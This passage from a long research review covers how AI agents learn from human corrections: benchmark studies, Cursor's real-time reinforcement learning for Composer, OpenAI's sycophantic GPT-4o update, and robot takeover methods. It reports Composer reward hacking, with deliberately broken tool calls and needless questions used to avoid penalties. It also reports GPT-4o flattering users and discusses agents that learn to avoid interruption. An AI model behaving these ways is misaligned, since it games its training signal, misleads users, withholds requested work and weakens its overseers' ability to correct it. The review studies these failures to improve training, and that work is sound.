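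Liu and colleagues also followed 20 π-Bench tasks closely. LiveAsset approved work that still missed a requirement in 10 of 78 runs, and TellOnce did so in 35 of 78. When LiveAsset's checker identified an unmet requirement, the agent fixed it in 18 of 19 cases. The checker failed to detect most of the remaining failures, so better detection would help more than extra rounds of revision.

Replay is a poor test of scope because the user wants the same thing as last time, so an agent that copied its last approved answer would do well.

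### Transfer: different requests

Transfer tests use different but related tasks. PAST-Bench has 60 test tasks covering note sharing, helpdesk work and knowledge bases. SkillEvolBench has 90, covering work such as document processing and scheduling. The figures are overall task scores, again with GPT-6 Luna first and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash second.

| Transfer test | No past interactions | Whole history in the input | TellOnce | LiveAsset |
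|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAST-Bench | 0.641 / 0.601 | 0.933 / 0.957 | 0.749 / 0.803 | 0.956 / 0.866 |
| SkillEvolBench | 0.815 / 0.824 | 0.857 / 0.870 | 0.806 / 0.858 | 0.861 / 0.884 |

LiveAsset scored higher overall than TellOnce, Mem0 and a system that wrote reusable instructions. It also beat them on the PAST-Bench tasks that differed most from the earlier ones. But giving the agent the whole history worked almost as well as LiveAsset in three of the four comparisons, and much better in the fourth, where it scored 0.957 and LiveAsset scored 0.866. On PAST-Bench with GPT-6 Luna, LiveAsset's lead over the whole history was equal to little more than one task out of 60.

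Putting the whole history in the model's input was practical in these tests because the histories were short, averaging fewer than two user follow-ups per learning task. A company with thousands of corrections couldn't put them all in the model's input. These tests don't measure how well LiveAsset would work at that scale, where it would be most useful.

TellOnce's low scores also need caution, because a rival team ran it on tasks unlike the coding work it was designed for. The simulated users pointed out a concrete problem where they could and otherwise stated the change they wanted, which suits LiveAsset's method better. On SkillEvolBench with GPT-6 Luna, TellOnce did slightly worse than an agent with no past interactions.

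*After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) offers a reason why transfer varies so much. Zhang and Lin gave an agent the record of a failed task, the record of the same task after a correction, or no record, and then gave it a new task. In insurance and consulting workflows, the agent completed 67 of 100 new tasks with the full corrected record, 42 with no record and 23 with the failed record. In banking, law and consulting projects, the corrected record did not help overall. When the agent received only text from the earlier task, it completed 45 of 100 new tasks with the corrected record and 47 with no record.

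In the first group, much of the useful lesson was a procedure that applies whatever the customer wants: open a ticket, do the work, close the ticket. In the second group, the correction sometimes concerned a choice that suited only one project. One user had approved a valuation that discounted cash flows at the end of each year, and the next request explicitly asked for mid-year discounting. The agent calculated both but delivered the version the earlier user had approved. It passed the same task when it had no record. Zhang and Lin picked out such cases by hand and ran each condition once, so the cases illustrate a possible cause but don't show how common it is.

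### The value of the explanations

Liu and colleagues tested LiveAsset's explanations by removing them from the input to both the agent and the checker, while keeping the requirements, facts and checks. Satisfaction fell by 3.4 to 13.7 percentage points across the three replay benchmarks and two models. In five of the six comparisons, removing the explanations lowered satisfaction more than either switching off the checks or learning from the corrections without the agent's surrounding replies and results.

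This is the most direct evidence so far that giving a reason helps a deployed agent follow a correction. An important limitation is that the researchers removed explanations only in replay. LiveAsset uses explanations mainly to judge whether a requirement applies, but in replay the requirements come from the same request, so the benefit may have come from clearer instructions rather than better judgement of scope. Running the same experiment on PAST-Bench, with some tasks where an old requirement no longer applies, would separate these two effects.

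The experiment may also exaggerate the effect. LiveAsset wrote each requirement to accompany an explanation, so some requirements may make little sense alone. A system designed without explanations would probably write fuller requirements. A model inferred all these explanations from the conversation, so the results don't show whether reasons people write themselves, as Airbnb's staff do, would help as much.

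### Simulated users and real reviewers

Zhou and colleagues compared their simulation method with five real researchers at 790 points in past conversations. The simulation corrected the agent at 95% of the points where the researcher had done so, and made no correction at 94% of the others. The content of its corrections was less realistic than their timing, and reflected the same preference as the researcher's only about two thirds of the time.

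Real people are also harder to work with than simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 participants with 31 simulators on the same service tasks. It concludes that simulated users are too cooperative and too alike, rarely ambiguous or frustrated, and that agents succeed more often with them than with people. The choice of simulator also matters. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by nearly nine points. TellOnce used one model to play all three of its users, although their profiles differed.

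In both experiments, the simulated users based their corrections on hidden profiles or the benchmark's scoring criteria, and the researchers scored the agent against those same standards. Databricks' test shared this weakness. Liu and colleagues also checked each generated correction for accuracy before the agent saw it, whereas nobody does this for a reviewer with 50 cases to finish.

The users' preferences were also consistent and never changed halfway through. Each store of lessons in the main TellOnce experiments served a single user, so two reviewers never disagreed about the same case. Zhou and colleagues tested changes to existing rules only in small separate experiments, such as the one with 16 real cases.

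Most importantly for overrides, the simulated users were never mistaken about what they wanted. *SWE-Touch* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when users are mistaken. It had users make code edits that conflicted with the task, and coding agents then failed 15.9% of the cases they had mostly solved before. In 63.3% of the failed runs examined, the agent had kept the user's conflicting change to the end.

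A mistake saved in an agent's memory can cause failures on later tasks. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests agents that save users' false claims to their notes. When the user took the claim back in conversation, failures on later tasks in the same field fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% for one agent and from 37.9% to 35.1% for another. Telling the agents to edit their notes worked better, reducing failures to 30.3% and 31.6% respectively.

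TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it, and LiveAsset keeps earlier requirements unless later feedback contradicts them. This is sensible if the user is always right. But if a reviewer wrongly taught either system that cracked lamps never need a photograph, the system could keep applying that lesson until somebody noticed the missing photographs and corrected it.

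## Cursor's Composer and ChatGPT: users' reactions used as reward

Cursor has trained Composer, its coding agent, on the reactions of real developers. They are less reliable than the simulated users who tested TellOnce and LiveAsset, who always knew what they wanted, but using their reactions avoids the need to simulate users. Unlike Bugbot, which turns developers' replies into written rules, this method turns their reactions into a reward and uses it to update the model's weights. Developers don't have to write down their reasons, and what the model learns can reach users within hours.

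### A simpler case: accepting a suggestion

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

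0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor can move this threshold by changing the rewards. If the reward is a for an accepted suggestion and −b for a rejected one, the threshold is b/(a + b).

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, a general way to train a model on rewards. The calculation is only valid for outputs from the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version to get data for the next. For Tab, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

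The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model mainly learned to leave out suggestions that people would have rejected, which is useful because unwanted suggestions are distracting.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer read a long suggestion for 11 seconds and then accepted it, the system would already have recorded a rejection, and the model would be trained to treat the suggestion as bad.

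### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for correct and concise code, with further rewards for coding style and communication. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argued that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They therefore added training on real sessions, in a repeating cycle:

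1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with it.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version.

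The cycle takes about five hours, compared with weeks for Airbnb's live system. As with Tab, the speed means the data comes from a version of the model close to the one being trained. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

They don't publish the formula for the reward, though they mention that part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. They do report an A/B test, in which some users received the newly trained version of Composer 1.5 and others the version before it:

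| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but hard to interpret without the starting values, the margins of error or the number of users. For example, if users kept 80% of edits before and the change is relative, they would now keep just under 82%. The shorter wait could also explain some of the drop in complaints, even if the code was no better.

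A larger problem is that the first measure counts only the edits Composer makes. Suppose users would keep 90% of its edits on 60 easy requests and 40% on 40 hard ones. If Composer attempts everything, users keep 70 of 100 edits. If it attempts only the easy requests, they keep 54 of 60, so the rate rises from 70% to 90% while users lose 16 edits they would have kept. To rule this out, Cursor would need to report how often each version made any edits. This is a practical concern because an earlier round of training had taught Composer to avoid risky edits.

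### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways the designers did not want. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's training on real users.

The first involved tool calls, the formatted commands an agent uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these examples could never earn a negative reward. As a result, Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

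A behaviour can become more common without ever being rewarded. Suppose Composer makes 100 attempts at a difficult kind of task, of which 20 succeed, 60 fail and 20 contain a broken call. In the simplest form of the method, success gets +1 and failure gets −1. Training uses only the 80 genuine attempts, whose rewards total −40, so it makes genuine attempts less likely. Broken calls receive no penalty, so they make up a growing share of all attempts. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

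The second case involved clarifying questions. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns +1, a rejected edit earns −1, and not editing earns 0. If the chance that the user keeps the edit is p, the expected reward for editing is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

At p = 0.4 this is −0.2, so the model does better by not editing, as it does whenever an edit is more likely to fail than succeed. Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written.

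The arithmetic is the same as for Tab, but producing nothing is much worse for the user here. Tab makes suggestions unprompted, whereas Composer's user has asked for a piece of work and may well prefer an attempt with a 40% chance of success to no attempt, since they can always reject the result.

The answer to a useful question might raise the next edit's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. That edit would then have an expected reward of 0.6, and crediting the question with that reward would encourage the model to ask it. A needless question would leave the chance at 0.4 and waste the user's time. If every question gets a reward of 0, useful and needless questions are rewarded equally. A fixed penalty for every question is no better, since it would also discourage the useful ones.

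Cursor's real reward is more complicated than this example. Jackson and colleagues write that the incentive to avoid editing never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, and that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had left the reward unchanged. They noticed the problem through monitoring and adjusted the reward until the rate was stable, but they don't describe the adjustment.

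Tests before each release can easily miss a gradual shift like this. A release every five hours means about 33 releases a week. A 1% drop in the editing rate might not count as a significant decline, but if every release caused one, the rate would fall by more than a quarter in a week. To detect this, Cursor would have to compare new versions with one from weeks earlier as well as with the latest.

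Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the feedback comes from real users, because a benchmark records a higher score while a user who needs working code will object, so each attempt at cheating becomes a bug report. This is plausible for faults that users notice quickly. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that appears a week later comes too late to affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, since users will judge a finished result.

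### When a learner avoids or seeks interruption

Composer's needless questions resemble a problem that Orseau and Armstrong analysed ten years earlier in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), where they asked how an agent that learns from rewards will respond if people sometimes stop it. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the walk to the door, the average reward for outdoor work is therefore 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still cares more about the boxes outside.

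An agent can also learn to seek interruptions if being interrupted brings more reward than continuing. Composer's broken tool calls were similar because they let the model avoid tasks on which it was likely to get a negative reward. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias, and discarding Composer's broken calls did introduce one.

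Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and not as part of its task. After a history h, the probability that the agent takes action a is

θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the behaviour that the interruption imposes, such as stopping. I(h) is how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. The factor θ starts below 1, so that the agent can sometimes explore situations in which people would normally stop it, and rises towards 1 over time. The agent is safely interruptible if π still ends up as good as the best policy for a task without interruptions. Such an agent learns to act as if people will never interrupt it again, even if they keep doing so.

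Whether this works depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After earning a reward r and arriving in situation s′, they move the estimate towards different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where a′ ranges over all possible next actions
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

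The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning calculates its estimate as if the best action will follow, so a forced stop doesn't lower it. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, including a forced stop, so it gives lower values to situations in which people intervene.

Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a small example in which γ = 0.5. An agent can get a reward of 0.9 at every step by staying where nobody can interrupt it, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It can also get a reward of 1 at every step by moving to a place where people may interrupt it, which is worth 2 if they never do. If they interrupt at least half the time and an interrupted step earns no reward, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. When people interrupt the agent, the modified version calculates its target from an action that the agent's own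 policy would have chosen.

These proofs don't cover Cursor's training. They assume a limited number of situations that the agent visits repeatedly. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which include the policy gradients Cursor uses for Tab and for Composer's simulated training, can be made safe in the same way. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the analysis to several agents and notes that a designer can make any agent interruptible, but the interruptions may still change what it learns.

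A more basic difference between an interruption and an override is whether the agent should learn from it. The robot should learn nothing from being shut down because of rain, since rain has nothing to do with how well it carries boxes. But the reviewer reversed the decision about the cracked lamp because she thought it was wrong. An agent that learned nothing from any override would be safely interruptible, but it would also repeat its mistakes.

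The shop can get most of what it wants by training the agent on the reviewer's replacement decision, without penalising the agent for being overridden. Training on the reviewer's refund teaches the agent how to handle a damaged lamp. Adding a reward of −1 for every override would give the agent a reason to prefer decisions that nobody checks, or to pass every awkward case to a person. Either would lower its correction rate without improving its decisions. The reason field also helps, because some overrides are caused by outside events. If a manager blocks all refunds while the payments system is down, this shouldn't count against the agent's decisions.

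### Tailoring Composer to one organisation

Jackson and colleagues write that they are "exploring ways to tailor Composer to specific organizations" or kinds of work. Cursor's May 2026 announcement of a new version, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, doesn't mention tailoring, so there is no public evidence yet that the method can teach Composer an organisation's preferences.

A single company may not produce enough data to train its own version of Composer well. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy and say that it takes large batches to make progress. One company supplies a tiny share of the billions of tokens in each cycle, so its own version would have to learn more slowly or from noisier data. In a shared model, reactions that reflect different companies' conventions may cancel each other out. By contrast, a written rule can settle a matter of house style after a single comment.

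Composer 2.5 does introduce a way to train on written feedback. A session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it is hard to tell from one reward at the end which step was wrong. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, and trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, and the hint lists the tools that do. The training changes the model's behaviour only for that turn.

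A reviewer's reason could serve as this kind of hint. If the shop inserted "Arrived damaged, not a change of mind" before the decision about the lamp, training could teach the agent to reach the same decision without the hint. It might also teach the agent to assume, as the reviewer did, that a cracked lamp was already cracked when it arrived. Cursor describes writing hints about coding style, communication and tool use, but doesn't mention taking them from users' corrections.

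### Flattery in the GPT-4o update

Cursor could see that broken tool calls and missing edits were faults. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with a fault that many users liked. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of the causes.

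OpenAI trains its models on a combination of rewards that measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

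A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. The honest answer wins on the main reward alone, but the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.70 if the two rewards have equal weight. The flattering answer wins whenever users' ratings make up more than 40% of the total weight, even though the main reward's scores stay the same.

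OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It doesn't report training the same model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so how much the feedback contributed is unknown. In some cases, memory of past conversations also made the flattery worse.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. Its standard tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The A/B tests were also positive, but they relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were likely to favour the same agreeable answers as the new reward. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well. Cursor's A/B tests may have a similar weakness, because they measure kept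 edits and dissatisfied replies, and its reward probably depends on these too.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Training on the thumbs data had changed the model's weights, so undoing its effects meant giving up the rest of the update too.

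OpenAI then changed how it approves releases:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the A/B results are good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the approval process.
- Expert testers' impressions carry more weight.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Announcements will include known limitations, even for small updates.

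Most of these changes concern detection. OpenAI also wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help where people come to regret acting on flattering advice, but less where they remain happy to be flattered. OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings, which it still considers often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

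The GPT-4o update shows that real users don't always expose reward hacking. Developers have a reason to complain when a program crashes, but people who enjoy bad advice may reward it. In effect, those users acted as reviewers who approved the wrong answers, and training on their approval changed the model for everyone.

### Two studies of corrections in chat logs

Unlike a thumbs-down, a user's next message often explains what was wrong. Two studies from 2025 tried to train models on such messages and came to different conclusions. Liu and colleagues at New York University (not the LiveAsset team), whose four types of negative feedback were described earlier, found the messages to be a noisy signal. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at Meta, reported large gains.

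Both looked for messages in which a user asked for an improvement, had a model rewrite the earlier reply to take the message into account, and trained a model on the rewritten reply. Much of the rest was different:

| | Liu and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | WildChat (everyday use of ChatGPT) and LMSYS (people comparing chatbots) | Users' messages from WildChat, with new replies from a small Llama model |
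| Model that rewrites | GPT-4o-mini, stronger than the models in the logs | The same small Llama model |
| Training | Fine-tuning on the rewritten reply | Preference pairs, with the rewritten reply above the original |
| Information about the user | None | A summary of the user's preferences, drawn from their past conversations |
| Filter | None described | Reward model removes rewrites that score below the original, and a second step removes other poor examples |

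Liu and colleagues compared these rewrites with answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the original request alone. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on up to 20,000 conversations at a time. The table gives their WildChat results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. Each cell lists Vicuna's score first, and higher scores are better.

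| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 / 3.09 | 26.0 / −19.0 |
| Random requests, fresh answers | 6.19 / 5.96 | 28.7 / 56.2 |
| Requests that drew a correction, fresh answers | 6.38 / 5.77 | 28.0 / 51.7 |
| Requests that drew a correction, answers that use it | 6.86 / 6.32 | 23.4 / 31.8 |

The corrections helped on the short questions but hurt on the detailed ones, where Vicuna did worse than before training. The LMSYS data gave the same pattern on WildBench, but on MT-Bench the corrections helped only Vicuna. Liu and colleagues also tried using only whether feedback was positive or negative. The results were again mixed, and Vicuna fell below its starting score on WildBench with both sets of conversations.

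One explanation they suggest is that users who write detailed requests have already said what they want. If someone asks for a graph and then asks for a label on the vertical axis, training on the rewritten reply teaches the model to add labels to graphs when nobody has mentioned them. That may help when a request is vague, but not when it is precise. This is the scope problem again, since the model learns from one user's follow-up to give everyone something extra.

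Jin and colleagues tested their model on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. For each message, a language model judge compared their model's reply with ChatGPT's original one, considering the user's history. The table shows how often the judge preferred the new reply.

| Training | Fits the user's preferences | Follows the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
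| Rewrites that ignore the user's feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites that use the feedback | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |

The model improved by 19.5 percentage points in total, but 13.8 of these came without using what the user had said. Only the other 5.7 points are evidence for learning from corrections. When the model also received a summary of the user's preferences during the test, the advantage of using feedback grew to 7.6 points. On two standard tests with no information about the user, this advantage was only 0.5 and 1.2 points.

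The two studies' results therefore differ less than their conclusions do. Both found little or no benefit from the content of corrections on general tests with demanding requests, while Jin and colleagues found a moderate benefit when the test was about pleasing particular users. The summary of preferences probably contributes to this benefit because it lets the model limit a correction's scope. For example, the model can learn to give more statistics to people who like them without doing so for everyone.

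Filtering is probably the main reason Meta's overall results look so much better. When Jin and colleagues trained on user-guided rewrites without a filter, the gains were only 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on the standard ones. With the filter, they were 23.4 and 17.7. (These last two figures don't quite match the paper's main results, but the mismatch is too small to affect the comparison.) Airbnb's results also depended heavily on a filter. However, Meta's filter uses a reward model trained on other people's preferences, so some of the gain attributed to users' conversations may come from that model.

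The rewriting model matters as well. Liu and colleagues used a stronger model, whose fresh answers were often better than its repairs of a weak model's replies. Even when a reward model was given the user's correction, it scored the repaired reply above the fresh one only 48% of the time for LMSYS and 44% for WildChat. Jin and colleagues' Llama model had no stronger model to imitate, so a user's comment was more likely to add new information. The training method also mattered. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on the preferred replies alone, but Jin and colleagues found in their experiments that training on preference pairs worked better.

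A weakness in Meta's method may have reduced the benefit of corrections. The users in WildChat were responding to ChatGPT, but Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's before training, so a request for more detail might follow a Llama reply that was already detailed. The filter would catch some of these mismatches, but a company that trains on its own model's conversations wouldn't have them.

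Jin and colleagues also tested whether feedback could improve reasoning. They simulated users who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong but did not correct it. Training on 10,000 such cases raised average accuracy on four sets of maths, science and general questions from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users took their comments from human experts' marking, so they were far more reliable than ordinary chat users. The experiment also did not test rewrites made without the comments, and such rewrites had accounted for most of the gain in the chat experiment.

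Another of their results is relevant to Cursor's plan to tailor Composer. With about the same amount of data, a model trained on conversations from 1,268 users did better than one trained on conversations from only 10. A company whose corrections come from a handful of reviewers is closer to the second case. That may be acceptable if the agent serves only those reviewers, but the 100 users in Meta's test were varied, as a shop's customers would be.

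## Robots: taking over the controls as teaching

A person supervising a robot can take over the controls and show it, movement by movement, what to do instead, whereas a chat user who dislikes a reply usually describes what was wrong with it. Research on robots also explains why a learner needs corrections even when it already has plenty of good examples.

### Why good demonstrations aren't enough

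Suppose a robot learns to steer by copying a skilled driver. The driver stays near the middle of the track, so the recordings rarely show the car at the edge. If the robot steers slightly wrong, it drifts towards the edge, where it has little to copy and is more likely to steer wrong again. Extra laps by the same driver don't help much, because they mostly show the middle of the track too.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and ε the chance that the robot departs from the expert's choice at any step, measured in situations the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost of plain imitation is at most

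expert's cost + T²ε

The square appears because the robot has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the added cost could be as much as 100, which is the highest possible cost of a 100-step task, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The average loss depends on whether the robot can recover. It is about 37 steps if the first mistake ruins every later step, but only one if the robot always recovers at once.

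Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the robot on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the robot act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The data now includes the edge of the track. The limit becomes

expert's cost + uTε

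plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the robot reaches during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the same numbers give an added cost of 1 instead of 100 (ignoring the constant). This depends on several conditions:

- The expert can recover quickly from the robot's mistakes. If one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the limit is no better than before.
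- A controller of the kind being trained can match the expert in the robot's own situations. These are more varied than the expert's, so an error rate of 0.01 may be harder to achieve.
- Over many rounds, the learning method does almost as well as the best single controller would have done. The proof assumes a mathematical property, strong convexity, that large neural networks generally lack.
- There are enough rounds of training. With only a few attempts per round, the proof needs a number of rounds that grows with u²T², which is 10,000 in this example before any constants.

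*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore cautions that these limits don't guarantee performance with a finite amount of data. But DAgger can work much faster in practice than the proof requires. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a person as the expert. Under plain imitation, recording more laps didn't make the kart fall off less often. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

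The DAgger experiments also included a Mario game, with a planning program as the expert. The program always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a learner that ended up pressed against one had no example of how to get free and often stayed stuck. DAgger's later rounds included this situation, and Mario learned to escape.

Overrides share this advantage because they always concern a situation the agent got into. The advantage is greatest when each action affects the next situation, as when a coding agent builds on its own earlier edits. The shop's returns agent has little opportunity to drift because it makes one main decision per customer.

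### Deciding when to take over

DAgger asks the expert to supply the right action without being fully in control, so a driver turns the wheel and the car doesn't respond as expected. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this is less safe and is likely to make the expert's answers worse. In its human-gated version, the person decides when to take over and when to hand back control. This version drove better than both DAgger and plain imitation, in simulation and with a real car.

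The robot can also request help. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that requests a takeover when several trained versions of the controller disagree or when the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. The person doesn't have to watch constantly, but the robot won't request help with a mistake if all the versions agree on it and the estimated chance of success is high. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of the takeover as a key influence on data quality and on how much the robot improves.

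### π∗0.6: demonstrations, takeovers and practice

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has combined takeovers with training on rewards. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. The company first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of a particular task. The robot then attempted the task itself. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts an expert watched and took over by remote control when the robot went wrong.

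A second model, the value function, estimates how many steps remain until the task is finished. It learns to do this from all these attempts. The training software uses the estimates to grade each movement by its advantage, which is how much more progress the robot made than expected. Suppose the value function estimates that a box needs another 1,000 steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 900. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +50. If the estimate is still 1,000, the advantage is −50.

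The grades help to trace a failure to its cause. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), uses the example of a robot that struggles to fit a filter holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. A good value function assigns a low grade to the grip as well as to the failed insertion. This complements takeovers because an operator who steps in only at the insertion shows the robot how to recover from a bad grip but not how to avoid one.

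The software labels each movement "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", usually setting the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts is positive. The model trains on all the data, with the label as part of its input, so failed attempts are still useful as examples of what the negative label means. In use, the model always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement that went with good progress.

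The human's movements during a takeover always get the positive label, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method for humanoid robots in shops, keeps this rule.

The table compares the final models with models that had learned only from demonstrations. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

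| Task | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with takeovers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50% |
| Folding 11 kinds of laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling boxes in a factory | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |

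These are substantial gains on difficult tasks. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping. The announcement gives a success rate above 90% for all three applications, but the paper excludes varied laundry from that figure. Amin and colleagues measured performance on varied laundry using button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

However, the paper doesn't isolate how much the takeovers contributed. The robot improved on the T-shirt task without any. The largest gains came on two tasks that included takeovers, but these were also hard and left a lot of room for improvement. Physical Intelligence could measure the contribution by training one model on espresso attempts with takeovers and another on the same number without.

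An experiment on a single fault is hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself about the data used. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, it learned this without any intervention data, but an appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same experiment. If the main text is right, marking attempts as successes or failures was enough to remove the fault.

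A laundry might have its own rule about which way a collar faces, so the 97% is encouraging for teaching robots an organisation's preferences. But the robot always started with the same shirt laid out the same way, so the experiment doesn't test whether the lesson carries over to other shirts, or whether the robot would wrongly apply it to a garment that should be folded differently.

Amin and colleagues don't expect takeovers alone to be enough. Taking over disrupts the task, corrections vary in quality even among experts, and people can't easily correct subtle aspects such as overall speed. They left takeovers out of the T-shirt task because the robot was becoming about as fast as the people who had taught it, which made it hard to correct. In the company's view, demonstrations define a behaviour, takeovers refine the strategy, and practice perfects it.

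Physical Intelligence announced a successor in *π0.7* (April 2026). The company says that this general-purpose model performs many tasks as well as models trained for one task each. That would be convenient for users but could make it harder to limit what a correction changes. If one model handles both boxes and coffee, retraining it on a correction about boxes could also change how it makes coffee, which can't happen when each task has its own model.

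### When the person at the controls is clumsy

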